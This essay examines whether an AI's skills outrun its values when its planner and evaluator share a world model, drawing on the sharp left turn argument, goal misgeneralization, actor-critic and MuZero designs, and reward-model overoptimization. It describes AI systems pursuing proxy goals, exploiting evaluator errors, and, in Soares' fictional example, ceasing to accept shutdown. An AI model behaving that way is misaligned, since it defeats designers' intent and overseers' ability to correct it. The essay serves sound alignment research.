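# Whether competence outruns values when an AI's planner and evaluator share one world model

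## The claim that competence outruns values

An artificial agent is a computer system that chooses actions to bring about some results rather than others. Its competence is how well it does so, and its values, or goals, determine which results it works towards. Much research on the safety of artificial intelligence concerns how the two relate. One well-known claim is that when an AI system meets situations unlike the ones it learned in, its skills will mostly still work, but the goals its designers tried to give it will stop guiding it as they intended. Writers in the field usually shorten this to "capabilities generalize further than alignment". Capabilities are skills, alignment is the match between what a system pursues and what its designers intended, and to generalize is to carry over to cases outside training.

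### The parts of an agent

A car's route planner is a simple example of a system with a world model, a planner and an evaluator. A world model is the part of a system that represents how things are and predicts what follows from actions. In the car, it consists of a map and a traffic forecast, which can be used to predict that the ring road will take forty minutes at half past five. A planner is whatever proposes and compares courses of action, in this case a search procedure that assembles and compares candidate routes. An evaluator is whatever scores states, outcomes or plans as better or worse and so steers the planner. The car's evaluator is a rule that scores routes, normally by travel time.

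These are names for jobs, and one component can do several of them. An engineer could point to the route planner's search procedure in its code. A large neural network may compare options somewhere inside its layers without an explicit search, and its scoring may be just as hard to locate.

The split is still useful because each job can go wrong by itself. If the map is out of date, the car heads for a bridge that no longer exists. If the search is poor, the car misses a shortcut. If the scoring rule leaves out something the driver cares about, the car finds a route that is excellent by the wrong standard, such as one through back streets past a primary school as the children are leaving. A better map or a faster search won't fix that.

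Engineers write a route planner's scoring rule by hand, but many AI systems get theirs from training, where it is easy to confuse the feedback with the goal that training produces. Suppose a taxi firm trains driverless cars by reinforcement learning. The car tries different ways of driving, passengers leave star ratings, and the training procedure adjusts the car's network to make the choices that led to high ratings more likely. The ratings are the reward signal. They are an input to the training procedure and may no longer exist once training ends.

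Halfway through a trip, no rating has come in yet, so systems of this kind often learn to estimate the reward still to come. Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2020), an engineering college, define reward as what is good right now and "value", in the technical sense, as the total reward an agent can expect from here on. In their example, an agent in a grid loses 0.04 points with each step and gets +1 or −1 at the end. A square five steps from the good exit has an immediate reward of −0.04 but a value of about 0.8, because the remaining steps subtract only 0.2 from the final +1. A learned estimate of value is one kind of evaluator.

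The finished car can pursue something other than the rating or the estimate. For example, non-stop roads may also have been the quickest in the city where it trained, and passengers may have given quick trips high ratings. Training could then have produced a car that looks for non-stop roads. Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it and need not become something the agent seeks. His example is a person eating pizza with friends. The taste triggers a reward in the brain, which makes the preceding thoughts more likely to recur, and those thoughts were mostly about the friends and the nearby pizza shop. Turner limits the argument to training methods that adjust behaviour directly, without a learned model of the environment, and he grants that the choice of method may affect which values a system ends up with.

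### The claim as Yudkowsky and Soares stated it

Two essays from 2022 put the claim in the form people now debate. One is *AGI Ruin*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about advanced AI. It lists reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad abilities at or above the human level, will be lethal by default. Item 21 ends with what he calls the central result: "Capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far." His main reason is that reality "hits back" at false beliefs in a way that it doesn't at wrong goals. In the next item he adds that a fairly simple core explains why intelligence works, and that alignment has no such core. Yudkowsky is much more pessimistic than Turner, but he makes a similar point: training a system hard on an exact objective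 doesn't put a representation of that objective inside it.

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, called the event he feared a "sharp left turn". He predicts that a team will at some point have a system that masters physics, bioengineering and psychology without specific training in its most impressive feats, and that at the same time "its alignment properties are revealed to be shallow, and to fail to generalize". His essay and Yudkowsky's both rely on an analogy with evolution. Natural selection shaped people to leave descendants, but the intelligence that took them to the Moon also gave them contraception.

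Soares illustrates the claim with a fictional company, OpenMind. It trains its systems in many games to pursue objectives that the staff describe in English, to let certain characters remove them from play, and to give correct answers to moral dilemmas. This works, and the staff conclude that alignment was easy. Then the systems' abilities grow rapidly. The training that stopped them from convincing themselves that bad situations are unlikely still holds, but the training that made them accept shutdown fails. Soares argues that this is because an accurate view of the odds helps with nearly any goal, whereas accepting shutdown gets in the way of most.

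For the general case, Soares compares good reasoning to a well in a landscape. Many different kinds of training will push a system into the well, because the same lessons about thinking accurately help everywhere. What the system is optimizing for is a free parameter, and Soares sees no equally strong pull towards the setting that the designers would prefer. In the terms used above, training in many environments should push world models and planners towards similar good solutions and leave the evaluator wherever it happens to be.

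Both men expect the gap to open only once capabilities generalize far, and Soares says that good results on moral questions before that point should reassure nobody. He concedes that people who doubt him are therefore likely to go on doubting until it is too late. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, tries to define the condition more exactly. He describes the turn as the arrival of AI that can do what scientific communities do, which is to generate ideas, select the good ones and build on them without end, but with no human help. He thought that publicly available models did not yet do this to any significant degree. An experiment on a weaker system therefore can't settle the forecast, but it can test the mechanisms behind it, such as whether training pins down goals less firmly than it pins down skills.

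### Distribution shift and goal misgeneralization

A distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it now faces. A self-driving taxi that was trained in summer undergoes one when it first drives in snow. Yudkowsky and Byrnes worry about less ordinary shifts. Yudkowsky counts a large rise in a system's own intelligence as a drastic shift, because it gives the system new options. Byrnes describes self-generated shifts, as when people invented video games and ice cream and then had to make choices in a world that contained them. If he is right, designers cannot avoid the problem by keeping an AI system in familiar surroundings, because a capable enough system will make them unfamiliar.

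*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two of the ways a system can fail under a distribution shift. In a failure of capability, the agent stops doing anything sensible, as when the taxi skids on the snow or sits at a junction. In goal misgeneralization, the agent keeps its skills but uses them for something other than the goal it was trained for. If the taxi that looks for non-stop roads is moved to a city where the motorway loops far out into the countryside, it drives faultlessly, never brakes, and delivers its passenger an hour late. In the paper's best-known demonstration, a video-game agent learned to fetch a coin at the right-hand end of each level and still ran to the right-hand end after the experimenters had moved the coin.

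Telling the two failures apart takes some care, because almost any behaviour can look purposeful if the purpose is chosen afterwards. The formal definition therefore compares two explanations of the agent's trajectory, the full record of its states and actions in the new environment. The first explanation is that the agent was pursuing some goal. What Langosco and colleagues call the agent mixture is the average probability of the trajectory across agents pursuing every possible reward function, weighted by how plausible each function was beforehand. The second explanation is that the agent was a device, a rule that maps situations to actions and optimizes nothing. The device mixture is the same kind of weighted average over possible devices. A policy (the agent's way of choosing actions) undergoes goal misgeneralization if its reward in the new environment is low and, on average, the agent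 mixture gives its trajectories a higher probability than the device mixture does. The same calculation also yields a probability for each goal the agent might have been pursuing.

The paper could do this calculation explicitly only in a small grid world. For the video games, it proposed a plausible goal for each agent and checked that the behaviour fitted it.

They also name two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization. Training must be varied enough to produce skills that still work after the shift. There must also be a proxy that was correlated with the intended goal in training but isn't later, as non-stop roads were correlated with quick trips. Neither condition is rare, but together they don't guarantee that the agent will learn to pursue the proxy.

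In a sense the taxi's own goal did generalize, since it looked for non-stop roads in both cities. But that goal had only ever partly agreed with the one the firm had in mind, and the agreement did not carry over to the second city. So when people say that values fail to generalize, they may mean that a system loses a good goal under new conditions, or that it never had one and new conditions made this visible. Goal misgeneralization covers both, because it is defined only in terms of behaviour. The definition also doesn't specify how often this happens. Examples of it prove that skills can carry over when the intended goal does not, which is a much weaker claim than Yudkowsky's general rule.

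### Three readings of "generalizes further"

"Further" is a word for distance, and neither Yudkowsky nor Soares supplies a unit. There are at least three things one might measure.

One reading of "outruns" concerns breadth, the range of situations in which something still works. The claim would then be that a system can act effectively in more kinds of situation than it can judge correctly. Byrnes summarises a decent case for the reverse, drawn from several writers, including Beren Millidge in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). People generally find it easier to say what they want to happen than to work out how to make it happen. Byrnes, for example, has no idea how to make a super-plague but is quite sure that he is against it. An AI system that had absorbed human preferences could likewise have sound opinions about plans far beyond its own ability to carry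 out. Byrnes replies that a system might well have such opinions, but that it is an open question whether its motivation to act on them survives when its concepts and options keep changing. That seems right, and it means that a test of breadth has to look at what steers the system's choices as well as whether it answers moral questions correctly.

Competence and values can also be compared by how much harm results when each fails. Langosco and colleagues point out that an incompetent agent can cause accidents, but a competent agent with the wrong goal can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states. Yudkowsky's claim might then be true in the sense that matters even if values held up in as many situations as skills did, because each failure of values would do more harm. Millidge sees the opposite asymmetry. An evaluator can assume the worst about an uncertain outcome and do little harm,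 while a planner with an uncertain model of the world has no comparably safe default, because it must get the details right to reach its target. He admits that such caution often makes an agent worse where exploring would help. A more serious limit is that caution works only if the evaluator detects its uncertainty, and a rule that scores routes by travel time would score the road past the school without flagging that anything is missing.

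The claim can also be read as being about repair, meaning how mistakes get corrected. If the taxi's map shows a bridge that no longer exists, the car reaches a river it can't cross, and both people and map-updating software can detect the error. If its scoring rule favours the wrong roads, the car still arrives, though late, and nothing in the road network marks this as an error. Passengers may complain, but correction then depends on people noticing the problem and on the firm still listening to them. Yudkowsky's remark about reality hitting back is about repair. So is Byrnes's version of the argument, in which experiments and self-consistency show whether an idea is true, but nothing equally dependable shows whether an outcome is good. This reading is probably the closest to what Yudkowsky meant in item 21. It is also the reading on which a system's internal design could matter most, since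 a correction to one part may or may not reach the others.

### Which architectures the claim covers

Neither essay ties the claim to a particular design. Yudkowsky expects the pattern from both natural selection and gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a neural network step by step to reduce its error. Soares's free parameter could be a line of code or something spread across a billion learned numbers. Byrnes, who ends up mostly pessimistic himself, is wary of such generality. He thinks that true statements about learning algorithms in general can show that something is possible, but that the category is too broad to settle whether a specific algorithm will behave in a specific way.

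The claim is easiest to believe about an ordinary route planner. It has a fixed evaluator, which stays the same and covers a limited range of cases while the planner grows more capable. Engineers can improve the map and the search for ten years, and the car will still rank routes by travel time. In a system with a shared world model, planning and scoring use the same learned representations. Whatever the system has learned about schools in order to predict traffic is then at least available when it scores a route past one. The scoring might still ignore that knowledge or attach to the wrong feature, or both parts might share a blind spot that the planner then exploits. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote as if such differences of design would not change the outcome. Would they change it, and on which of the three readings?

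## What it means for a planner and an evaluator to share a world model

A planner and an evaluator can share a world model in at least four ways, and whether sharing changes the outcome depends on what they share. Suppose the taxi firm wants to give its driverless cars a learned evaluator.

The firm could attach a scoring part to the network that already drives the car. The scoring part would take as input the features that the network extracts from camera images, such as a school ahead or a clear road, so the evaluator would have shared access to the planner's representations. The firm could also let the feedback for both jobs adjust the same weights, the learned numbers inside a network. With this shared training, a wrong prediction about a passenger's rating would change how the car represents the street, and so would a badly chosen turn. Or the firm could make two copies of a network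 pretrained on road video and train one to drive and the other to score, which gives them a shared origin. It could also use shared updates, so that the evaluator changes whenever the world model does, either because the evaluator depends on the part that changed or because the firm retrains it each time. Shared updates matter most for repair.

### How the four come apart

The firm can provide access without shared training by freezing the driving network and training a small scoring layer on top. The layer receives whatever the driving network represents, but passengers' ratings never change those representations. If schools made no difference to driving in the training city, the network may have no school feature for the layer to use.

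Reinforcement learning has real examples of other combinations. Many of its systems have an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard training method, uses the critic's estimates to help determine whether an action turned out better than expected, and makes the action more likely if it did. Moon, Lee and Song (2022), in *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a common design for agents that learn from images, in which the actor and critic share one encoder (the layers that turn an image into features) but each has its own small output layer, or head. Each can benefit from features learned for the other. But the two kinds of feedback may pull the encoder in different directions, and engineers have to use the same training settings for both.

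A variant called phasic policy gradient (PPG) trains the actor and the critic on some of the same targets but gives them separate encoders. The actor's encoder has a spare value head, which is periodically trained on the critic's targets. This adds information about value to the actor's features, while a penalty keeps the actor's choices as they were. The critic that guides the actor uses only its own encoder.

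An actor and a critic can be updated together without sharing weights. In PPO with two fully separate networks, both change after every batch of experience. Conversely, Moon and colleagues built an agent whose actor and critic share one encoder but learn on different schedules. Most of the time, a penalty holds the critic's outputs at their old values while the actor learns and the encoder changes. The critic learns in less frequent sessions that use more data. They had found that a critic trained on many game levels tends to memorize the states it has seen. The delay reduced this, and the agents played better on levels they had never seen.

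In language models, a planner and an evaluator can share an origin and little else. A developer can build the answering model and the reward model, a network trained on human or AI judgements to score answers, from copies of the same base model. Their weights then change separately. The reward model receives the finished text of an answer but none of the features the answering model computed while writing it. If the developer doesn't update the reward model while the answering model learns, the reward model is a fixed evaluator despite the shared origin.

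### Programs that play games

A conventional chess engine has none of these links. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), DeepMind's paper on AlphaZero, describes the engines of the two decades after Deep Blue beat the human world champion in 1997. They score positions using features that grandmasters devised, with carefully tuned weights, and they search through a vast tree of possible moves. The search and the scoring use the same description of the board, but programmers wrote that description by hand, along with the rules for what each move does, and making the search faster doesn't change how the engine scores positions.

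The first AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, had a policy network to propose moves and a value network to predict the winner. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) points out that the two had almost the same architecture, but DeepMind trained them independently. Networks with the same architecture can learn quite different features when they are trained separately.

In AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind (2017) combined the networks for choosing moves and predicting results into one, which it described as more efficient to train and evaluate. A single stack of layers processes the board and feeds two heads, one that gives a probability for each move and one that predicts the result. The heads therefore share low-level representations, as the survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) observes. Training reduces the sum of two errors and a term that keeps the weights small. The first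 error is the gap between predicted and actual results. The second is the mismatch between the network's move probabilities and those produced by a search that used the network.

According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, merging the two networks raised AlphaGo Zero's playing strength by 600 Elo points. The joint network was slightly worse than separate networks at predicting moves, but it predicted results with less error. A player with a 600-point lead should score about 97 per cent against the weaker opponent. *Improving Model and Search for Computer Go* (2021) gives the same figure and credits another 600 points to a change in the type of layers, so the merger accounts for only part of AlphaGo Zero's progress. *Learning to Play* attributes some of the gain to regularization, meaning that training on two objectives made the network less likely to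 fit chance patterns in its training data.

So sharing made the evaluator more accurate and the part that proposes moves slightly worse. But the rules of Go define winning, so the value head only had to estimate who would win. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether a joint network also helps when the system has to learn the goal itself. AlphaGo Zero also lacks a shared world model in the full sense. Its two heads share a learned representation of positions, but the system uses rules supplied by DeepMind to predict what follows from a move.

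### MuZero and the limits of its model

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, a later DeepMind program that learns its model of the game. MuZero has three connected functions. A representation function turns past observations, such as images of the screen, into a hidden state, which is an array of numbers. A dynamics function computes the immediate reward and the next hidden state from a hidden state and a possible action. A prediction function estimates, from any hidden state, which moves are promising and how much reward should follow. To plan, MuZero encodes the current situation once and then searches through imagined hidden states. Training runs the model forward five steps and adjusts all three functions together, so that the predicted rewards, values and move probabilities match what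 happened and what the search recommended. MuZero equalled AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without access to the rules.

MuZero's training requires the hidden state to carry only what helps predict rewards, values and good moves, so it need not resemble the real state of the game. The planner and evaluator share this model very closely, but training it this way weakens the hope that a taxi's evaluator could draw on what the system had learned about schools for other purposes. The taxi would represent a school only insofar as the school affected ratings or the choice of route, so the shared model would give the evaluator little information that had not come from the ratings. An evaluator gains more from access to a world model that was trained on something besides reward.

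He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested how accurate such a model is for behaviour unlike that in its training data. They trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a moving cart, 30 to land a simulated spacecraft and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. Starting from states that the agents reached in play, they tried out sequences of actions and compared each model's predicted reward with the reward the real game would have given. Over short horizons the predictions were nearly perfect for the agent's own behaviour, but the errors grew as the sequences became longer or less likely under the agent's current policy. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training gave very inaccurate estimates for the better policies that the same agents adopted later.

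This matters for planning, because a search is supposed to find courses of action that the agent would not otherwise have taken. MuZero's search normally favours moves that its policy head rates as probable. He et al. removed that guidance and replaced the value head's estimates with random playouts in the model. In the pole task, the unguided search did far worse with the learned model than with the true dynamics. In the other two tasks, it failed completely with the learned model. They concluded that the policy head both saves time and keeps the search where the model is accurate.

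An earlier result from Schrittwieser and colleagues looks more encouraging. In Go, MuZero trained with searches of about a tenth of a second, but even when it searched for ten seconds a move, it kept up with a program that used a perfect simulator. The two results are compatible, because the policy head still guided MuZero's searches in Go. The tasks also differ a great deal, and He and colleagues warn against extending their conclusions to agents with other training objectives.

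Still, their result is a reason to doubt that sharing a world model by itself makes an evaluator reliable in unfamiliar situations. Their measure adds up predicted rewards along an imagined path, so it does not separate mistakes about what would happen from mistakes about how good it would be. The two are hard to separate in MuZero anyway, because its hidden states have no set meaning. In unfamiliar situations, this kind of system's planning and scoring can both go wrong for the same reason.

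### One network with several jobs

A developer can also prompt one language model to propose a plan and then prompt it again to judge the plan. Both roles use all the same weights, so any change to the weights applies to both. Whether the evaluator can access the planner's features depends on where the developer asks for the judgement. In the same conversation, the model can draw directly on the features it computed while writing the plan, but in a new one it receives the plan as text and computes its features again under different instructions.

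*Cosmos Policy* (2026), from NVIDIA and Stanford University, describes a robot controller that seems at first to combine planner, world model and evaluator in one network. The controller is a video-generation model pretrained by NVIDIA and trained further on demonstrations of robot tasks. It represents the robot's situation as a sequence of frames. Some hold camera images and joint positions, and others hold the next few movements, the predicted images afterwards and the expected reward. The network learns to fill in whichever frames are missing. For half of each training batch, it produces the movements and everything that follows. For a quarter, it is given the movements and predicts the future state and its value. For the last quarter, it predicts only the value.

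Training on all these targets helped the robot act. When the researchers removed the extra predictions from the training of the policy and the world model, the average success rate fell by 1.5 percentage points. When they started from random weights instead of the video model, it fell by 3.9 points. In its basic mode, though, the robot carries out the movements and can discard the predicted state and value, so neither affects what it does.

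Planning required better predictions than this network could give. Demonstrations mostly show success, and the network sometimes failed to predict that the robot would lose its grip on the slider of a ziploc bag. The researchers therefore fine-tuned it on 648 recorded attempts, with 90 per cent of each batch devoted to predicting future states and values. In what they call dual deployment, the original version proposes several actions, the fine-tuned version predicts and scores the result of each, and the robot carries out the highest-scoring one. This raised the average score on two difficult tasks with sweets, a bowl and a bag by 12.5 points.

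The planning robot uses one set of weights to propose actions and another to score them, a split that describing it as "one network" would hide. The evaluator and the world model share weights and improved together, while the part that proposes actions stayed the same. This is almost the reverse of a planner improving while its evaluator stays fixed.

The table compares these systems. Its last column refers to training, since all of them normally keep their weights fixed in use.

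| System | Evaluator reads the planner's representations | Feedback for both jobs adjusts the same weights | Both start from one pretrained network, then diverge | Evaluator changes when the world model is updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine with hand-written evaluation | No; there are no learned ones | No | No | No |
| PPO with separate actor and critic | No | No | No | Both networks change with each batch |
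| AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero | Yes | Yes | No; one network, trained from scratch | Yes, with the shared layers; the rules stay fixed |
| MuZero | Yes | Yes, including the model of what follows from actions | No | Yes |
| Reward model copied from the policy's base model | No | Only before the copying | Yes | Only if the developer retrains it |
| One language model that proposes and judges | Only within one conversation | Yes | No; the two never diverge | Yes |
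| Cosmos Policy when planning | No; proposals come from another version | Only in the first stage of training | Yes | Yes; the proposing version stays as it was |

### What an actor and a critic each need

Even where all the feedback passes through common layers, planning and valuing may depend on different things. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) investigated what the actor and the critic each learn when they have separate encoders. The study trained agents with PPO, PPG and Moon and colleagues' delayed-critic method, with and without a shared encoder. Most of the tests used Procgen, a set of 16 video games that generate their own levels, so agents can be trained on some levels and tested on others. Earlier studies had reported that agents with separate networks learned faster and did better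 on new levels.

Garcin and colleagues compared encoders using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. They estimated how much an encoder's features revealed about four things. The figures below are for PPO agents on Procgen and show changes relative to a shared encoder.

| What the features reveal | Actor's own encoder | Critic's own encoder |
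|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| How much reward will follow | +37% | +41% |
| Which action led from one moment to the next | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two moments follow one another | −96% | +324% |

With its own encoder, the actor kept more information about actions and lost nearly all the information about how one moment leads to the next. The critic's encoder kept less information about actions and more about how one moment leads to the next. The same kind of specialization appeared with all three training methods.

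They explain why with an imaginary assembly line. An agent inspects parts one at a time and accepts or rejects each, and the episode ends early if it accepts a defective one. To act well, the agent needs just two internal states, one for "accept" and one for "reject". The critic needs many more because it has to predict the total reward to come, which also depends on how many parts are left. The critic's states can't replace the actor's, because two moments can have the same expected reward even when one part is sound and the other defective. An actor that received only the critic's ideal representation could not tell such parts apart, and its best policy would be to reject everything.

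From this, Garcin and colleagues argue that a representation optimal for both parts "will generally be impossible under a shared architecture". The claim relies on a strict definition of "optimal", under which the representation must allow the lowest possible error and also be as compact as possible. A large enough network could hold the features for both jobs and fail only on compactness. But extra size did not make up for sharing in their experiments, where an agent with separate encoders outperformed a shared one with four times as many parameters. These networks had at most a few million parameters, and it is unclear whether the result would hold for models with billions.

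Compactness has a practical side, because features that identify the training level invite the actor to memorize. Garcin and colleagues prove that the gap between an agent's average return on its training levels and on the full range of levels is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{|L|}\, I(Z_A;L)}$$

Here |L| is the number of training levels, D is a constant that reflects how large returns can be, and the last term is the information that the actor's features carry about which level it is in. This is an upper bound, and the actual gap may be much smaller. But a critic tends to need information about the level, since future reward depends on it, and a shared encoder passes that information to the actor. In such cases sharing could narrow the distance between competence and values in an unwelcome way, by making competence generalize less well.

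AlphaGo Zero seems to be a counterexample, since merging its networks made it much stronger. The difference may lie in the data. Go has one set of rules, and a program that plays itself can generate unlimited new positions, whereas Moon and colleagues, for example, trained their Procgen agents on 200 levels. Garcin and colleagues found that putting value information into the actor's features helped when that information came from large and varied batches of experience. This fits the explanation, though none of these studies tested it by comparing the two settings directly.

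Separate weights do not completely isolate the two parts either. The actor's separate encoder contained 37 per cent more information about value than a shared one, although it was not trained to predict value. Garcin and colleagues traced the increase to the agent's experience. The critic's estimates affect which actions training reinforces, and the agents ended up in situations that contained more information about value. The actor's encoder extracted nearly the same share of that information.

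### Access without use

A planner and an evaluator can share weights and still use different features, because planning and valuing call for different information. In the simplest case, each head has its own weight for every feature and adds up the weighted features. Suppose the taxi's shared layer has a feature that is active when a school is ahead. The head that plans routes may give this feature a large weight because schools slow afternoon traffic, while the head that scores routes may give it a weight near zero because passengers' ratings never depended on schools. A route's score would then be almost the same whether or not it passes a school, even though training adjusted the shared layer for both heads.

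The results on separate encoders suggest that a shared layer will contain some features that serve mainly the actor, some that serve mainly the critic, and some that serve both. They do not show which features are which, because mutual information measures what a layer contains, not how each head uses it. To find out, an experimenter would have to alter one feature at a time and see whether the actor's choices change, the critic's scores change, or both.

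The same gap can appear when the world model improves. If the taxi firm trains the shared layers to recognize schools earlier and more reliably, the car's traffic forecasts should improve immediately. But its score for the road past the school won't change much until a rating or correction increases that feature's weight in the scoring head.

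## When a fixed evaluator steers general search

For a system with a fixed evaluator, the argument that competence outruns values has four premises:

1. A more capable planner reaches options unlike those on which engineers trained or tested the evaluator.
2. The evaluator does not improve as the planner does.
3. The evaluator's scores for the new options contain errors.
4. The planner chooses high-scoring options, so it chooses them partly for the errors that raised their scores.

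The premises alone show only that the chosen option will tend to be worth less than its score suggests. They don't show that better search will eventually make results worse by the designers' own standard, though people often conclude this.

### How well the premises hold

How far a planner strays from familiar options depends on how it searches. A simple method for language models is best-of-n, in which the model writes n answers to a prompt and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. Every candidate is an answer the model could already have given, so a larger n only makes rarer answers more likely to appear among the candidates. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, and each update builds on the last.

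*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured distance from the original model by KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.4 for ten answers and 5.9 for a thousand. In reinforcement learning, it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. It is only a crude guide to danger, because a model can drift in ways unrelated to the reward.

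*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) starts from the idea that best-of-n goes wrong on answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. In its experiments, as n grew, ordinary best-of-n improved and then got worse, while a more cautious selection rule kept improving. This fits the idea that unfamiliar answers are the problem, although caution might also help with other kinds of error.

Whether the evaluator stays the same depends on the system's design and on whether the developer retrains it. The experiments below mostly keep it fixed during optimization.

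Nearly every learned evaluator makes errors, but some errors do no harm. If a scoring rule overrates every route by the same amount, it still ranks the routes correctly. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses this case to show that an inaccurate proxy need not mislead best-of-n, since errors can change which option is chosen only if they differ between options.

If they do differ, the planner will favor plans that the evaluator overrates, even when it isn't searching for the evaluator's errors. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bid tends to come from someone who overestimated the item's worth. Similarly, when a planner picks the top-scoring plan from a long list, that plan's score tends to be too high.

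### Ten options and a thousand

A small calculation shows how large this loss is. Suppose each option has a true value U, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The evaluator scores each option as U plus an independent error Z with the same distribution, and the planner picks the highest-scoring of n options.

| Options compared | Winner's average score | Winner's average true value | True value if the evaluator made no errors |
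|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

Half the variation in scores comes from true value and half from error, so on average half of any high score is luck. Gao and colleagues give the general rule, which for variables with mean zero is

$$E[U \mid \text{score}=s] = s\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(U)}{\mathrm{Var}(U)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

A noisier evaluator makes the fraction smaller but never negative. When the planner searches a thousand options instead of ten, the gap between score and true value roughly doubles, from 1.09 to 2.29, and so does true value. The designers are better off with the wider search, even though the evaluator has not improved and the planner has selected for its errors. A growing gap is therefore poor evidence that optimization is doing harm, and one has to check whether true value is still rising.

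### What makes true value fall

Suppose each option also has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a glitch that adds 10 points to its score and nothing to its true value, as when a data error records a road's travel time as zero. With ten options, the planner rarely encounters a glitch, and the option it picks has an average true value of 1.08. With a hundred options, that average rises to 1.61. With a thousand, it falls to about 0.97, because there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one option has the glitch, and the planner then almost certainly picks a glitched option.

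This glitch always adds the same amount, so a far larger search would find good options among the glitched ones, and the true value of the chosen option would recover. Heavy-tailed errors have no maximum size, so a longer search can always find a larger one. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. With such errors, an enormous score most likely comes from an ordinary option with one enormous error.

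Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They assume that error and true value are independent and that error has a sufficiently heavier tail than true value. As the required score rises, the average true value of the options that qualify returns to the average for all options. If the error instead has a light enough tail and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of qualifying options grows without limit. The name comes from Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" here means only that the optimization fails to raise true value.

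Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, worked out the cases where true value has an upper and a lower limit:

| Error in the score | Average true value as the planner compares more options |
|---|---|
| Normal | Rises towards the best possible value |
| Laplace, with somewhat heavier tails | Rises, then levels off above the average option |
| Student's t, with heavy tails | Can rise at first, but returns to the average option |
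| Normal, but largest for poor options | Can end below the average option |

In the last case, errors are no longer independent of true value. If an evaluator is least reliable about bad routes, bad routes will receive many of the most extreme scores, both high and low, and a long search will find the high ones. The planner can then do worse than if it had picked at random, even without heavy-tailed errors.

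Gui and colleagues express all these cases with one curve. Rank the options by score from 0, the lowest, to 1, the highest, and let Q(u) be the average true value of options at rank u. The average true value of the best of n is then

$$V(n)=\int_0^1 Q(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du$$

As n grows, the factor nuⁿ⁻¹ puts nearly all the weight on the highest ranks. With 64 options, the winner comes from the top 1 per cent about half the time. V(n) can fall only if Q decreases somewhere, so that some higher-scoring options are worse on average than some lower-scoring ones. An evaluator can rank options well overall and still have this fault at the very top, where a test of average accuracy would barely detect it.

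When a proxy diverges from the intended concept, more search can lead to worse results even without random error. For the taxi that looks for non-stop roads, fewer stops usually mean a quicker trip among ordinary routes, but a better search finds the long motorway loops. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model that has learned to prefer long answers because longer answers were better in its training data. Past some length, longer answers are no longer better, but the score keeps rising. In both examples, the proxy fails only when the planner gets beyond the range where it worked, so the premise about unfamiliar options matters much more here than in the calculation with normal errors.

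### Overoptimization curves

Gao and colleagues measured how far true quality rises and when it falls. Human judgements were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its scores "gold". They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of its comparisons between pairs of answers. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

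The proxy score kept climbing while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gold scores:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Roughly, α describes how much the gold score gains early in optimization, and β describes how quickly the proxy's faults reduce that gain. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β. The researchers chose the curve's formula using data on up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Since independent normal errors can't make true value fall, the researchers attribute the decline mostly to answers outside the range the proxy had learned to judge.

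Larger proxy models had smaller values of β, so their gold scores held up under more optimization. The researchers also compared two sizes of the language model being optimized. The model with 6 billion parameters gained less than the one with 1.2 billion, because it started from a better position, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence and the gap between proxy and gold was nearly the same. This is some evidence against the claim that a more capable planner exploits a fixed evaluator more. In these experiments, the amount of optimization mattered more than the size of the model being optimized. However, the researchers tested only two sizes, and they note that neither model was capable of deliberately manipulating the proxy. The gold score was also another network's output, so the curves don't capture any difference between what labellers reward and what people want.

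*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same shape in methods that train a language model directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these results, although a simple quadratic in d fitted them about equally well. Removing the separate evaluator therefore does not necessarily remove the problem.

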